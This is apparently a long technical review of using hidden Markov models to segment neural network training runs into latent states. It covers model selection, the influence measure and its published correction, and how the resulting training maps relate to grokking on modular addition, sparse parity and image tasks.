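One PolyPythias model size has n = 1,540 checkpoints. Going from five states to six with full covariances adds 130 parameters, so BIC improves only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 130 × ln(1,540)/2 ≈ 477. AIC improves if it rises by more than 130.

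BIC and the HMM both treat neighbouring checkpoints as separate pieces of information, even when they are nearly identical. Suppose that a sixth state would raise the log-likelihood by 100, too little for either criterion. If researchers had saved ten times as many checkpoints from the same runs, each old checkpoint would have about ten near-copies, and the gain would be close to 1,000. The BIC threshold would rise only to 627, so the sixth state would pass easily even though the training had not changed.

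Replacing n with a smaller number, such as the number of runs, does not help, because it lowers the penalty for each parameter and leaves the inflated likelihood unchanged. It is better to fit the model to fewer checkpoints or to score it on whole held-out runs. The probml tutorial *Gaussian HMM* leaves out one sequence at a time and averages the held-out log-likelihoods. This guards against states that fit the quirks of one run, but less well against extra states that fit a smooth drift shared by all the runs, because those states also fit the drift in the held-out run.

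BIC values are comparable only for the same data on the same scale. A Gaussian density can exceed 1, so a log-likelihood can be positive and a BIC far below zero. According to the documentation of *H2M*, a set of MATLAB functions for HMMs, changing the units shifts the log-likelihood by a fixed amount per number observed. Dividing 14 metrics by ten at 1,540 checkpoints would raise the log-likelihood by about 49,600 without improving the fit. So the BIC of −124,400 that Hu and colleagues report for the image dataset CIFAR-100 doesn't mean the model fits better there than on stabilised modular addition, where the BIC was 760.

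The CIFAR-100 score is weak evidence that the covariances were full. An HMM of the L2 norm alone scored −1,851. Under diagonal covariances, the log density of a checkpoint is a sum of 14 separate terms, one per metric, so the other 13 metrics would each have had to contribute about five times as much as L2 to produce the score for all 14. Full covariances explain the gap more easily, because metrics that move together almost determine one another. The evidence is weak because on ordinary modular addition the score was worse with all 14 metrics (−5,724) than with L2 alone (−14,070).

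### How the studies chose K

Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with the lowest BIC on their held-out runs. This gave three states for stabilised modular addition, five for both versions of CIFAR-100, and six for ordinary modular addition, sparse parity and the digit-recognition task MNIST. Computing BIC on held-out runs is slightly odd, because a model with too many states already does worse on runs it hasn't seen, and BIC's parameter penalty then counts against it a second time. This probably favours fewer states, which they wanted anyway. For MultiBERTs the held-out data is a single run, which is little to base a choice on.

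The package's worked example compares models with up to eight states and selects eight by BIC. Because eight was the largest number tried, a model with more states might have a lower BIC, so the example gives little evidence that eight is the right number.

Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for all five model sizes so that the sizes could be compared. Five was near the BIC optimum for each size but not always the optimum itself, so a size better described by four or six states was still fitted with five.

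Elgaar and Amiri also used five states, following van der Wal and colleagues, and then checked the choice by fitting models with every number of states from 1 to 20. Both BIC and AIC were lowest at five. The agreement is more informative than either result alone because AIC penalizes extra parameters much less than BIC does. It suggests that the fit improves very little beyond five states. However, the larger models may have stopped at poor local optima, which would also make their scores worse. Fitting each number of states from several starting points would distinguish between these explanations.

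Guan used many more states, 11 for 35 periods of Reddit posts and 16 for 56 periods of Yelp reviews. Guan chose these numbers mainly by BIC and used the likelihood of held-out seeds as a check. The final fit used one averaged observation of three numbers per period. For the Reddit data, 76 parameters were therefore estimated from 105 numbers, and each state covers about three periods. One of the 16 Yelp states never occurred in the most probable path. With so little data per state, the exact boundaries are less reliable than the broad division of the timeline.

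### How long a state lasts

The chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint, so the probability a of staying determines the whole distribution of stay lengths, as well as their average of 1/(1 − a) checkpoints. The distribution is geometric, and a stay lasts exactly m checkpoints with probability aᵐ⁻¹(1 − a). The most probable length is always one checkpoint, however long the average. With an average of five, 20% of stays last one checkpoint and 13% last ten or more.

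A standard hidden Markov model assumes that the time spent in each state follows a geometric distribution, but training runs are far more regular than that. In the smallest PolyPythias networks, the second state began at about step 5,000 and the third at about step 38,000, so the second lasted about 33 checkpoints. A geometric distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 32 checkpoints. The ten runs differed by only 700 steps at the first boundary and 3,500 at the second, so the length of the second state varied by perhaps four checkpoints. A hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each state its own distribution of lengths, would describe these runs better.

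The mismatch in stay lengths may not change the labels much. With an average stay of 33 checkpoints, a run is 32 times more likely to stay in its state than to leave it at each step. A shift of one standard deviation in 14 independent metrics can change the relative density of two states by a factor of about 1,100. The metrics therefore usually outweigh the transition matrix, which mainly stops the labels from flickering when two states fit about equally well. The mismatch matters more for predicting when a run will leave its current state.

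Each state has a fixed mean, which is a second mismatch with real runs. If the weight norm falls steadily by two standard deviations while the run stays in one state, the Gaussian models the fall as noise with a variance of 2²/12 = 0.33. Full covariances can capture that several metrics fell together, but not the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling them within that stay would leave the likelihood unchanged. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume linear, discrete and Markovian dynamics, and expect that a model with weaker assumptions could capture more.

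### Other ways to divide a run

In a left-to-right HMM, each state can only continue or move to the next one. The user sets the forbidden entries of the transition matrix to zero before fitting, as in an example in the hmmlearn documentation, and they stay at zero because every update multiplies by the old value. With five states and full covariances, this removes only 20 of 619 parameters, so the reason to use it is the assumption that states occur in a fixed order. Guan chose it because the data were chronological and a past period should not return. It would suit training runs that all follow one path, but it would fail on runs that skip a state or go back to an earlier one, which are the runs that interested Hu and colleagues most. Guan notes a similar drawback, since a seasonal pattern in the reviews would have to appear as a new state each time. A looser version allows jumps forward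 but no returns. It can represent runs that diverge and later reach the same state, but not runs that go back to an earlier one.

An autoregressive HMM deals with drift. Each state predicts the next observation from the last one:

zₜ = Aₖ zₜ₋₁ + bₖ + noise

Each state k has its own matrix Aₖ and vector bₖ. If a norm goes 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, a single state with the rule "half the previous value" describes the whole sequence. Eleanor Batty and colleagues used such a model to divide videos of behaviour into segments, and Hu and colleagues suggest trying it on training runs. The model also reduces the problem of near-copies, because a checkpoint that is almost determined by the previous one no longer counts as new evidence about the state's mean.

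Autoregression adds many parameters: with 14 metrics, a full matrix Aₖ brings each state to 315 and a five-state model to 1,599. A diagonal Aₖ, in which each metric depends only on its own past, reduces the total to 689. Autoregression also assumes evenly spaced checkpoints, so fitting the model to PolyPythias would mean dropping the closely spaced early ones. Two runs whose norms shrink at the same rate towards the same value would share a state even if one norm is much larger than the other, so the model is better suited to questions about how the weights are moving than to questions about where they are.

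Change-point detection uses no latent states. It searches a single series for the moments when its level, slope or spread changes, usually with a penalty for each extra break. It needs only one run, and each segment can have its own slope. Many versions of the problem can be solved by exact search, which needs no restarts. But segments from different runs have no common labels, so a researcher can compare when two runs changed but not whether they changed to the same thing. The method is therefore better suited to dating changes than to finding which runs took the same route. Guan names it, along with a constrained form of k-means clustering, as an alternative for future work.

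## Turning the fitted model into a map of training

A six-state HMM of the 14 metrics has up to 749 fitted numbers, too many to read directly. Hu and colleagues condense them into a training map, a diagram whose nodes are the latent states and whose arrows, or edges, are the moves between states that runs actually make.

### Nodes and edges

To draw the map, a researcher first infers each run's sequence of states, for example with the Viterbi algorithm. A model with six states has 30 possible moves between different states, and the fitted transition matrix usually gives many of them a small positive probability. Hu and colleagues set a move's probability to zero if the move appears in no run's inferred sequence.

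For example, suppose three runs have the sequences A A B B C, A B B C C and A A A C C. Two runs move from A to B and then to C, and one moves straight from A to C. No run moves from B to A, C to A or C to B, so the map leaves out those edges. State A is a fork, where different runs move on to different states. If all three runs had visited A, B and C in that order, the map would be linear, even if they had stayed in each state for different lengths of time.

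An edge stays on the map even if only one run in 40 uses it, so Hu and colleagues print the number of runs beside the edges at a fork. They count all 40 runs, including the eight held out when fitting the HMM. A run can return to a state and leave it again by another edge, so the counts can add up to more than 40, as in one image-classification experiment where 29 runs took one edge out of the starting state and 12 took the other.

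These counts differ from transition probabilities, which apply to a single step between checkpoints. If runs stay in a state for 33 checkpoints on average, the probability of leaving is about 0.03 per checkpoint, even if every run eventually leaves by the same edge.

The spacing of checkpoints also affects which edges appear. If a run passes through B between two saved checkpoints, it seems to jump from A to C, so an edge from A to C may only mean that the run went through B quickly. A single doubtful label can add an edge too. Edges that appear in only one run, at one checkpoint, are therefore worth checking against the underlying metrics.

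### Differences between state means

The label on an edge from state j to state k comes from μₖ − μⱼ, the difference between the two states' mean metric values. In the earlier four-checkpoint example, state A has a mean norm of 1 and state B a mean of −1, so the edge from A to B would be labeled "norm ↓2". But the Viterbi path crosses from A to B between checkpoints 2 and 3, where the norm falls only from 0.2 to −0.2. The difference between two states' means can be much larger than the change between the checkpoints on either side of the crossing.

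Each edge label is the difference between two states' means, so the labels along a path sum to the difference between its first and last states. In Hu and colleagues' map for modular addition, the mean L2 norm of state 3 is 1.68 standard deviations below that of state 1, so the L2 changes along any route from 1 to 3 sum to −1.68. State 2 is 0.59 below state 1, so the norm falls by a further 1.09 on the edge from 2 to 3. State 5 is 2.08 below state 1, so when a run moves from 5 to 2 its typical norm rises by 1.49, then falls again if the run continues to 3.

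Each edge has 14 such differences, one per metric. Hu and colleagues show the three for the metrics that most strongly influence the probability of the state the run is entering.

### Deriving the influence measure

The influence measure starts from the filtered probability of state k at checkpoint t, here written pₖ. Let cₖ be the joint density of state k at checkpoint t and all the earlier observations. Then:

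pₖ = cₖ · N(zₜ; k) / [c₁ · N(zₜ; 1) + … + c_K · N(zₜ; K)]

Taking logarithms turns the product and the division into a sum:

log pₖ = log N(zₜ; k) + log cₖ − log [c₁ · N(zₜ; 1) + … + c_K · N(zₜ; K)]

The influence of the metrics is the absolute value of the derivative of log pₖ with respect to the current observation zₜ. log pₖ has three terms to differentiate.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½ (zₜ − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (zₜ − μₖ) plus a constant, where Σₖ⁻¹ is the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. Its derivative, which the rest of the derivation calls gₖ, is:

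gₖ = Σₖ⁻¹ (μₖ − zₜ)

With a single metric, this is the distance from the observation to the state's mean, divided by the variance. The derivative of log cₖ is zero, because cₖ depends only on earlier observations. For the last term, the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity. Each density N(zₜ; h) has the derivative N(zₜ; h) · gₕ, so the result is an average of the gₕ in which each state's weight is its filtered probability. Putting the three together gives the closed expression in the appendix of Hu and colleagues:

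influence on state k = | gₖ − (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_K g_K) |

The answer is a list with one number per metric. When only two states, j and k, are plausible, it simplifies to:

influence on state k = (1 − pₖ) · | gₖ − gⱼ |

### Influence near a boundary

Suppose there is one metric and two states, which have means 0 and 2, variance 1, and equal probability before the observation. For any observation z, g is 0 − z for the lower state and 2 − z for the upper one, so the two values differ by 2. The influence on the upper state is therefore twice the probability that the run is in the lower state.

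| Observation | Probability of the upper state | Influence on the upper state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.04 |

An influence of 1 means that a rise of 0.01 in the metric raises the state's probability by about 1%, from 0.500 to 0.505. At an observation of 3, the same rise adds only 0.04%, because the state's probability is already close to 1. The influence keeps growing on the other side of the boundary because it measures change in the log of the probability, and a small absolute rise is a large proportional one when the probability is low.

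Influence therefore fades as a state becomes certain. The factor 1 − pₖ is the same for every metric, so certainty alone does not reorder them, but deep inside a state all 14 influences are close to zero. The ranking is most informative near a boundary, where a modest change in a metric could still change the label. Hu and colleagues sensibly compute it at the checkpoint where a run enters the new state.

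Some runs count more than others because the paper averages the absolute influences over runs. A run that enters a state with probability 0.5 has 25 times the weight of an otherwise similar run that enters with probability 0.98, so the order of the metrics on an edge mostly reflects the runs whose entry was least certain. If checkpoints are far apart, few runs may have a checkpoint near the boundary.

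### Strongly correlated metrics

With full covariances, the inverse matrix Σₖ⁻¹ makes the ranking fragile when metrics nearly duplicate each other. The table below shows an example with three metrics, each with variance 1, and the same covariance matrix in both states. X and Y are strongly correlated, and Z is independent of both. The influences omit the common factor 1 − pₖ.

| Correlation of X and Y | Difference in means (X, Y, Z) | Influence (X, Y, Z) |
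|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.50, 0.50, 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.0, 0.9, 2.0 | 5.48, 4.52, 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.9, 1.0, 2.0 | 4.52, 5.48, 2.00 |
| 0.98 | 1.0, 0.9, 2.0 | 2.98, 2.02, 2.00 |

A change of 0.1 in one mean moves Z from first place to last and makes the influence of X eleven times larger, because the correlation between X and Y leaves them almost no room to differ. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of X − Y is only 0.02, so a gap of 0.1 between the two counts as strong evidence. Lowering the correlation to 0.98 nearly halves the influence of X. Adding 0.01 to each variance, the kind of constant that software uses to stop a state from collapsing, has about the same effect.

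Many of the 14 metrics overlap in the same way. For example, the variance of the weights is nearly the average squared weight when the mean is close to zero, so it tends to move with L2. On one edge of the CIFAR-100 map, Hu and colleagues report changes of 0.75 in the average singular value and 0.76 in both L1 and L2. Because these metrics overlap and their changes are nearly equal, their order on the edge's label means little. Diagonal covariances would remove the instability, but the HMM would then count the same evidence several times when assigning states.

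A researcher could check a ranking of metrics by refitting the HMM to different subsets of the runs and reporting how often each metric reaches the top three. They could also group L1, L2, the variance of the weights and the average singular value as "the size of the weights", to avoid reading much into their order.

### The correction to the paper

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, ranked metrics differently. A reader, Nguyen Hung Quang, then pointed out what the final version's acknowledgements call "a significant error". Quang and Khoa Doan suggested the derivative above, and Hu and colleagues adopted it in the version published that December.

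In the first version, Hu and colleagues ranked the metrics for state k by the diagonal entries of Σₖ⁻¹. They considered only the density under state k, reasoning that if an observation becomes more likely under that state, the state's probability rises. But changing an observation changes its density under every state, and the density may rise more under another state than under k. They then differentiated the log density after shifting one metric by one unit. The result had one term from the shift and another from the observation's distance from the mean. They dropped the second term because it does not depend on the size of the shift, but it differs from metric to metric and, apart from its sign, is gₖ, the slope they needed. The term they kept measures how sharply the log density curves.

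In the one-metric example, the old rule gives 1 at every observation for both states. It also ignores the means. Suppose one metric has a variance of 0.01 and the same mean in two states, while another has a variance of 1 and means that differ by 2. The old rule scores them 100 and 1. The corrected measure rightly gives the first metric no influence, because it doesn't differ between the states. The old rule also favours redundant metrics, because a metric's diagonal entry in the inverse covariance is large when the other metrics predict it well. In the table above, the old rule would always rank X and Y ahead of Z.

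The correction changed many of the printed labels. The figures below are the sizes of the differences in means, in standard deviations.

| Edge | Top three, first version | Top three, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 1 → 3 | L2 1.68, σ(w) 1.99, L1 1.83 | σ(w) 1.99, L2 1.68, L1 1.83 |
| Modular addition, 1 → 2 | L2 0.59, L1 0.88, L1/L2 1.05 | L2 0.59, L1 0.88, μ(λ) 1.29 |
| Destabilised CIFAR-100, 3 → 2 | L2 0.10, μ(λ) 0.17, L1 0.18 | μ(λ) 0.17, L1 0.18, L1/L2 2.12 |
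| Stabilised modular addition, 2 → 1 | L2 2.08, σ(w) 2.24, L1 2.25 | σ(λ) 2.00, σ(w) 1.56, μ(λ) 1.11 |

The destabilised CIFAR-100 edge shows the problem. The first version listed three metrics that had barely moved and left out one that had moved by 2.12 standard deviations. Across the 18 edges that both versions label, L2 ranked first on 14 in the first version and 7 in the final one, and the number of edges where it was in the top three fell from 16 to 12. The final version still describes L2 as one of the most important metrics in all settings, although L2 appears in no label for stabilised modular addition or the MultiBERTs language models.

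In the last row of the table, the value for σ(w) changed as well as the order, and a new ranking cannot explain the changed value. In the first version, this row has the same three metrics and values as the row for a different edge, 1 → 5 in ordinary modular addition. Hu and colleagues probably copied the row by mistake.

The correction did not change the structure of the maps. Both versions give the same number of states for each task, the same number of runs on each edge and the same convergence times.

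One sentence in the results is almost certainly left over from the first version. It appears in both versions and attributes the top three metrics for modular addition to the states "via the learned covariance matrices". This fit the original measure, but the corrected one also uses the means, the observation and the state probabilities, and the final version's labels for the same edges follow a different order. A preprint copy of the corrected paper also keeps the old label for the destabilised CIFAR-100 edge, so the journal version is the safer source for labels.

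### Reading an edge label

In the final version, the label on the edge from state 1 to state 2 in modular addition begins with "L2 ↓0.59", meaning that the mean L2 norm is 0.59 standard deviations lower in state 2 than in state 1. Hu and colleagues standardised each run separately, so the standard deviation is that of the norm across a single run's checkpoints, and the same label can correspond to different absolute decreases in different runs.

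L2 is listed first on this label even though it changed the least of the three metrics. Its position depends on how sensitive the probability of state 2 was to L2 when runs entered that state, while its number shows how far apart the two states' means are. The first metric listed is often not the one that changed most.

The label also doesn't show that the fall in L2 caused anything. The HMM assigned those checkpoints to state 2 because their metrics fitted its Gaussian, so it would be circular to say that the norm fell because the run entered state 2. Weight decay and learning can also move L2, L1 and the singular values together. To test whether the norm affects learning, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Ziming Liu and colleagues did this by confining the weights to a ball of fixed L2 norm during training, which countered grokking.

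## Matching states to grokking and other phase changes

Hu and colleagues compared their training maps with phase changes on four standard tasks, each with 40 seeds. On modular addition and sparse parities, where small networks grok, the maps branch into different paths. On the image tasks CIFAR-100 and MNIST, where learning is smoother, every run follows the same path.

### Modular addition

For modular addition, Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation on 3,831 of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. They used a weight decay of 1 and batches of 2,048 examples, copying the set-up from Neel Nanda and colleagues. The HMM has six states. Every run starts in state 1 and reaches a low loss in state 3, but runs leave state 1 in three different ways.

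| Path | Runs leaving state 1 this way | Mean convergence epoch | Change in L2 on leaving state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 2 | 1,810 ± 71.5 | −1.68 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 | 2,950 ± 104 | −0.59 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 | 5,450 ± 313 | −2.08 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a run converges at the first epoch where its validation accuracy exceeds 90%. The L2 changes are in standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call the drop on the fast path "just-right" because it is larger than on the ordinary path and smaller than on the slowest one.

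The path through state 2 is slow only compared with two of the 40 runs, and the slowest group contains just four more, so the finding depends on six unusual runs. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If 104 epochs is a standard deviation, the two fast runs are far outside the ordinary group. If it is the standard error of a mean over 34 runs, the standard deviation is 104 × √34 ≈ 606 epochs, and the fast runs are 1.9 standard deviations below the ordinary mean, about where the fastest one or two of 34 ordinary runs would fall.

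These runs were unusually sensitive to the seed. Judging from the group means alone, the standard deviation of the convergence times was at least 26% of their average. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran ten grokking configurations with five seeds each and found that this figure was typically 8%. The highest, 18%, occurred near the settings where networks stop grokking within the allotted steps. Seeds differed more in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), where ten seeds of a tiny network learning addition modulo 10 generalised anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760.

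### Where memorisation and generalisation fall

In the modular addition runs, the training loss drops to nearly zero and the validation loss rises while the run is still in state 1. The validation loss becomes low in state 3. The run therefore changes state when the network generalises, but not when it memorises the training data.

The weight norm may explain why the HMM has no boundary at memorisation. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tracked the norm in similar modular addition runs. It rose while the network memorised, peaked near step 340 and then fell under weight decay, and the network generalised during the fall. If state 1 covers the high norms on both sides of the peak, the training loss collapses in the middle of that state, and the first boundary comes later, after the norm has fallen some way.

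Nanda and colleagues divided their run into three phases. The epochs given here come from *Grokking*, a set of course notes by Sri Harsha and Nikhil (2024). The network memorised the training data by epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, it built a circuit, a set of weights that work together, which computes the sum by rotating around a circle. Both losses stayed flat in this phase while the sum of squared weights fell. In the cleanup phase, up to epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the test loss dropped.

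These phases may correspond to states 1, 2 and 3. The runs of Hu and colleagues were faster, so only the order of events is comparable, but the norms fit fairly well. On the ordinary path, the norm falls a little on entering state 2 and more on entering state 3. However, Nanda and colleagues defined their phases by removing the circuit's frequencies from the network and measuring the loss, which Hu and colleagues did not do for their runs. Their metrics also leave out the embedding matrix, which places the inputs on the circle.

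The two fast runs are a problem for this match because they skipped state 2 but still generalised. They must have built a generalising circuit too, presumably while their metrics looked more like state 1 or state 3, so a run can go through a stage of learning without entering the latent state matched to it.

Other weight-based measures also detect some phase changes and miss others. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) counts "traps", unusually large singular values that remain after a weight matrix's entries are shuffled. The count stays near zero before and during generalisation, and becomes clearly nonzero only in a third phase, when further training makes test accuracy fall again. All seeds went through the three phases in the same order, but the trap count marks only the second change.

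One could test the match directly by measuring the gap in each run between the epoch of generalisation and the nearest change of state, then comparing it with the gap obtained using another run's state boundaries. If the states track the phase change, the gap should be clearly smaller with the run's own boundaries. Hu and colleagues report no measure of this kind.

### The "just-right" drop

The labels along any route from state 1 to state 3 add up to 1.68, so this figure is not specific to the fast runs. The fast runs differ in making no stop on the way, so it is not very surprising that they arrive sooner.

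The path through state 5 is more informative, because the four runs that took it overshot the norm of state 3 before they returned to state 2. Sri Harsha and Nikhil describe the slow paths as optional phases with a high L2 norm. That description fits state 2, but state 5 has the lowest mean norm of the four states on these paths.

Hu and colleagues also write that the timing of generalisation "is affected by how fast" the norm drops after memorisation. An edge label gives the size of the difference between two states but not the speed of the change, so two runs can take the same edge even if one takes five times as long.

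Standardising each run separately also ties the size of a drop to its timing. A norm that stays at one level and then falls to another drops by 2.0 standard deviations if the fall comes halfway through the recorded checkpoints, and by 2.5 if it comes a fifth of the way through, however large the raw fall was. A run that generalises early may therefore have a different standardised norm from a late one even if their raw norms start and end at the same values. The standardised drop is a poor explanation of convergence time because it partly reflects that time.

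Even a clean relation between norm and speed would be a correlation across seeds, so "correlated", the word Hu and colleagues use in their next sentence, is the better description. The initial weights or the data order could affect both the norm and the speed of learning. Speed could also affect the norm, since a network that builds its general circuit early can discard its memorised solution early, after which its norm falls.

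### Sparse parities

In the sparse-parity task, the input is a string of 40 bits, of which only three matter, and the network has to learn which three. The correct output is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1. Hu and colleagues describe the rule as an AND of the three bits, which is a different function, but they took the set-up from work on parities by Boaz Barak and colleagues. The network trained on 1,000 random examples in batches of 32.

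This map also forks at the start. The fast path goes directly from state 2 to state 5, and the L2 norm falls by 0.19 standard deviations. The slow path first goes through state 0, where the norm is 0.11 higher than at the start, and then reaches state 5. In the poster by Hu and colleagues, 39 runs take the slow path and one takes the fast path. If one run in 40 takes the fast path on average, there is a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) that another set of 40 seeds would contain no fast runs, and the early fork would then disappear from the map.

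The rise of 0.11 is also small beside the other changes on the same edge, where the L1 norm falls by 0.61 and the ratio L1/L2 falls by 0.32. When the sum of absolute weights falls while the L2 norm rises slightly, large weights are growing and many small ones are shrinking. A network that has to ignore 37 of its 40 inputs needs its weights to change this way, so the slow runs seem to be making progress when they enter state 0.

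It's also unclear whether sparse parity always involves grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but none trained on sparse parity did. Truong and colleagues, however, saw grokking on sparse parity, at a norm that depended on the weight decay but hardly on the learning rate. A pattern in the parity map may therefore not be evidence about grokking in general.

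### Image classification

Hu and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both maps are linear, meaning that all runs on a dataset go through the states in the same order. The 40 CIFAR-100 runs go through states 4, 1, 3, 2 and 0, and differ only slightly in how long they stay in each. Their L1 and L2 norms grow at every step, and the norms also grow steadily in the MNIST runs.

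The steps are nearly equal in size. On the CIFAR-100 map, the twelve labelled changes range from 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations and average 0.74. A metric that rises steadily through a run would give almost the same result. Its standardised values would go from −1.73 to 1.73, and cutting that range into five equal parts puts neighbouring means 0.69 apart. For MNIST, which has six states, a steady rise would give 0.58, and the nine labelled changes average 0.59.

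The boundaries on these maps therefore need not mark any event in training. The phase change in modular addition has no matching state boundary, and the image tasks probably have state boundaries where no phase change occurs. The difference between forked and linear maps is still real, because seeds lead to different metric trajectories on some tasks and nearly identical ones on others. Whether a map forks depends at least as much on the training set-up as on the task, since changes to the network and its training can add or remove forks.

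### Does the norm control the delay?

Hu and colleagues write that their "just-right" finding fits the hypothesis of Ziming Liu and colleagues that grokking happens only once the weights reach a suitable norm, sometimes called the Goldilocks zone. Later experiments support part of this hypothesis, but not its claim that a norm can be too low as easily as too high.

Truong and colleagues first recorded the total weight norm at which ordinary runs generalised. It stayed nearly constant over a tenfold range of learning rates (48.9, 48.7 and 49.1), while the time taken to generalise changed sevenfold. They then rescaled the weights after every update to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this critical value. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise for addition modulo 59, with 16 seeds per setting.

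| Held norm, as a multiple of the critical norm | Two-layer network | One-layer attention model without layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so none of these norms was required, but the delay grew roughly exponentially with the norm. At the smallest modulus, 31, however, a network held at the low norm of 0.85 did not generalise within the budget. Truong and colleagues suggest that the solution can't form efficiently below some minimum norm.

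The attention model is the closer match to the transformer of Hu and colleagues, but its results are hard to reconcile with the path through state 5, the lowest-norm state. In the attention model, a norm 15% below the critical value made generalisation nine times faster, yet the four runs that entered state 5 were the slowest. Their norm probably did not fall below the workable minimum, because that problem appeared only at the smallest modulus, and 113 is much larger. More likely, state 5 has a low norm only relative to the rest of its own runs, or something else slowed those runs. A brief dip in norm should not have much effect in either direction, because when Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal.

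The weight norm may also affect grokking through the size of the logits, which the HMM does not receive. Logits are the scores that a network gives each possible answer before it converts them into probabilities, and larger weights produce larger logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) tests this with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Holding the norm 15% above the critical value lengthened the delay 3.4 times. Dividing the logits by a constant to restore their usual size removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. With a squared-error loss, the norm had about half the effect and did not work through the logits. Hu and colleagues compute all 14 of their metrics from the weights alone, so their HMM cannot separate the size of the weights from the size of the outputs.

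Truong also copied one network at step 800, after it had memorised its data, and continued training the copies with their norms held at different values. A copy held 15% above its starting norm took 3.3 to 3.4 times as long to generalise as one held at its starting norm. The copies started from the same weights, so differences in initial weights can't explain the result. A training map only provides comparisons across seeds, which can't rule out that explanation.

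Grokking doesn't always involve a fall in norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who found networks that grokked modular addition without weight decay while their norms rose. An HMM fitted to those runs would presumably associate the transition into the generalising state with a rising norm. The "just-right" drop in norm is therefore at most a finding about networks trained with weight decay.

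### Competing circuits and shrinking weights

The norm also matters in the common explanation of grokking, in which a generalising circuit slowly displaces a memorising one. *Two Speeds of Learning* summarises the version by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay eventually favours the generalising circuit because it needs smaller weights. In this account the norm falls because the network is changing circuits, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that the norm has to fall before the network can generalise. Both explanations predict a high-norm state followed by a low-norm one at the time of generalisation, so the training map does not distinguish between them.

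A third account concentrates on how fast the norm shrinks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a delay that depends on the logarithm of a norm ratio, which Truong and colleagues write as

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised its data, V* is the squared norm at which it generalises, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The constant κ measures how quickly the norm contracts. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) estimated κ for 13 seeds of a one-layer transformer, with a median of 0.27 and an interquartile range of 0.27 to 0.42.

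With the learning rate (0.001) and weight decay (1) used by Hu and colleagues, a run's squared norm would take about 2,030 updates to fall to a third of its starting value at κ = 0.27, and 1,310 at κ = 0.42. Both runs pass through the same norms, but the faster one spends fewer checkpoints at intermediate values, so the HMM may never put it in the intermediate state. Smooth shrinkage at different speeds could therefore make the map show both 1 → 3 and 1 → 2 → 3, even if the runs learned the same thing. It does not explain the path through state 5, where the norm goes down, up and down again.

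### Noise-driven escape

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that a network groks when the randomness of training on small batches eventually pushes it out of a poor solution. Under weight decay, a network can have several stable solutions, each of which has learned a different number of features of the data. Every small step away from a poor solution raises the loss, so the network stays there, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call such a state metastable. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, because large batches and small learning rates make training less noisy.

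Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random initial weights, the network learned both in about 10 epochs. When started from a solution with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. When started with neither feature, it stalled twice in a row, for a total delay of more than 10,000 epochs. As they varied the learning rate tenfold, the logarithm of the waiting time closely followed the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991).

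This account fits the HMM's assumptions better than the other accounts do. A metastable solution is a good candidate for a latent state, and an escape caused by random noise is equally likely at every moment, as is a transition out of a given state in an HMM. Ersoy and Wiesner also predict that grokking can proceed in stages, up to one per feature, which would look like a path through several states.

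The evidence from ordinary grokking is less favourable. The linear network was delayed only when Ersoy and Wiesner put it in the trap themselves, whereas the modular addition runs started from random weights. They reply that a network with many features to learn will pick up some and stall on others. But Truong and colleagues trained on all the examples at once, which removes batch noise, and their networks still grokked. The learning rate didn't have the predicted effect either. With the norm held at its critical value, successive doublings of the learning rate shortened the wait by 29%, 32% and 36%. If the logarithm of the wait were proportional to one over the learning rate, the second and third cuts would have been about 16% and 8%.

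Convergence times also vary too little to come from a single random escape, for which the standard deviation of the wait is as large as the average. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the average, which would take a chain of about 156 random escapes with the same average length. A long preparation period of fixed length before a single escape could also reduce the relative spread. Noise could more plausibly have played a part in the modular addition runs of Hu and colleagues, which varied more and did use batches.

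The training map for modular addition is one piece of evidence against the linear version of this account. In a linear network, learning another feature adds to the weights, so each escape should raise the norm. On this map, the norm is 1.68 standard deviations lower in the state where runs generalise than at the start. A network that can memorise its training data might still escape to a solution with smaller weights, but Ersoy and Wiesner did not test this because their linear network cannot memorise.

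## Finding detour states and testing whether they slow training

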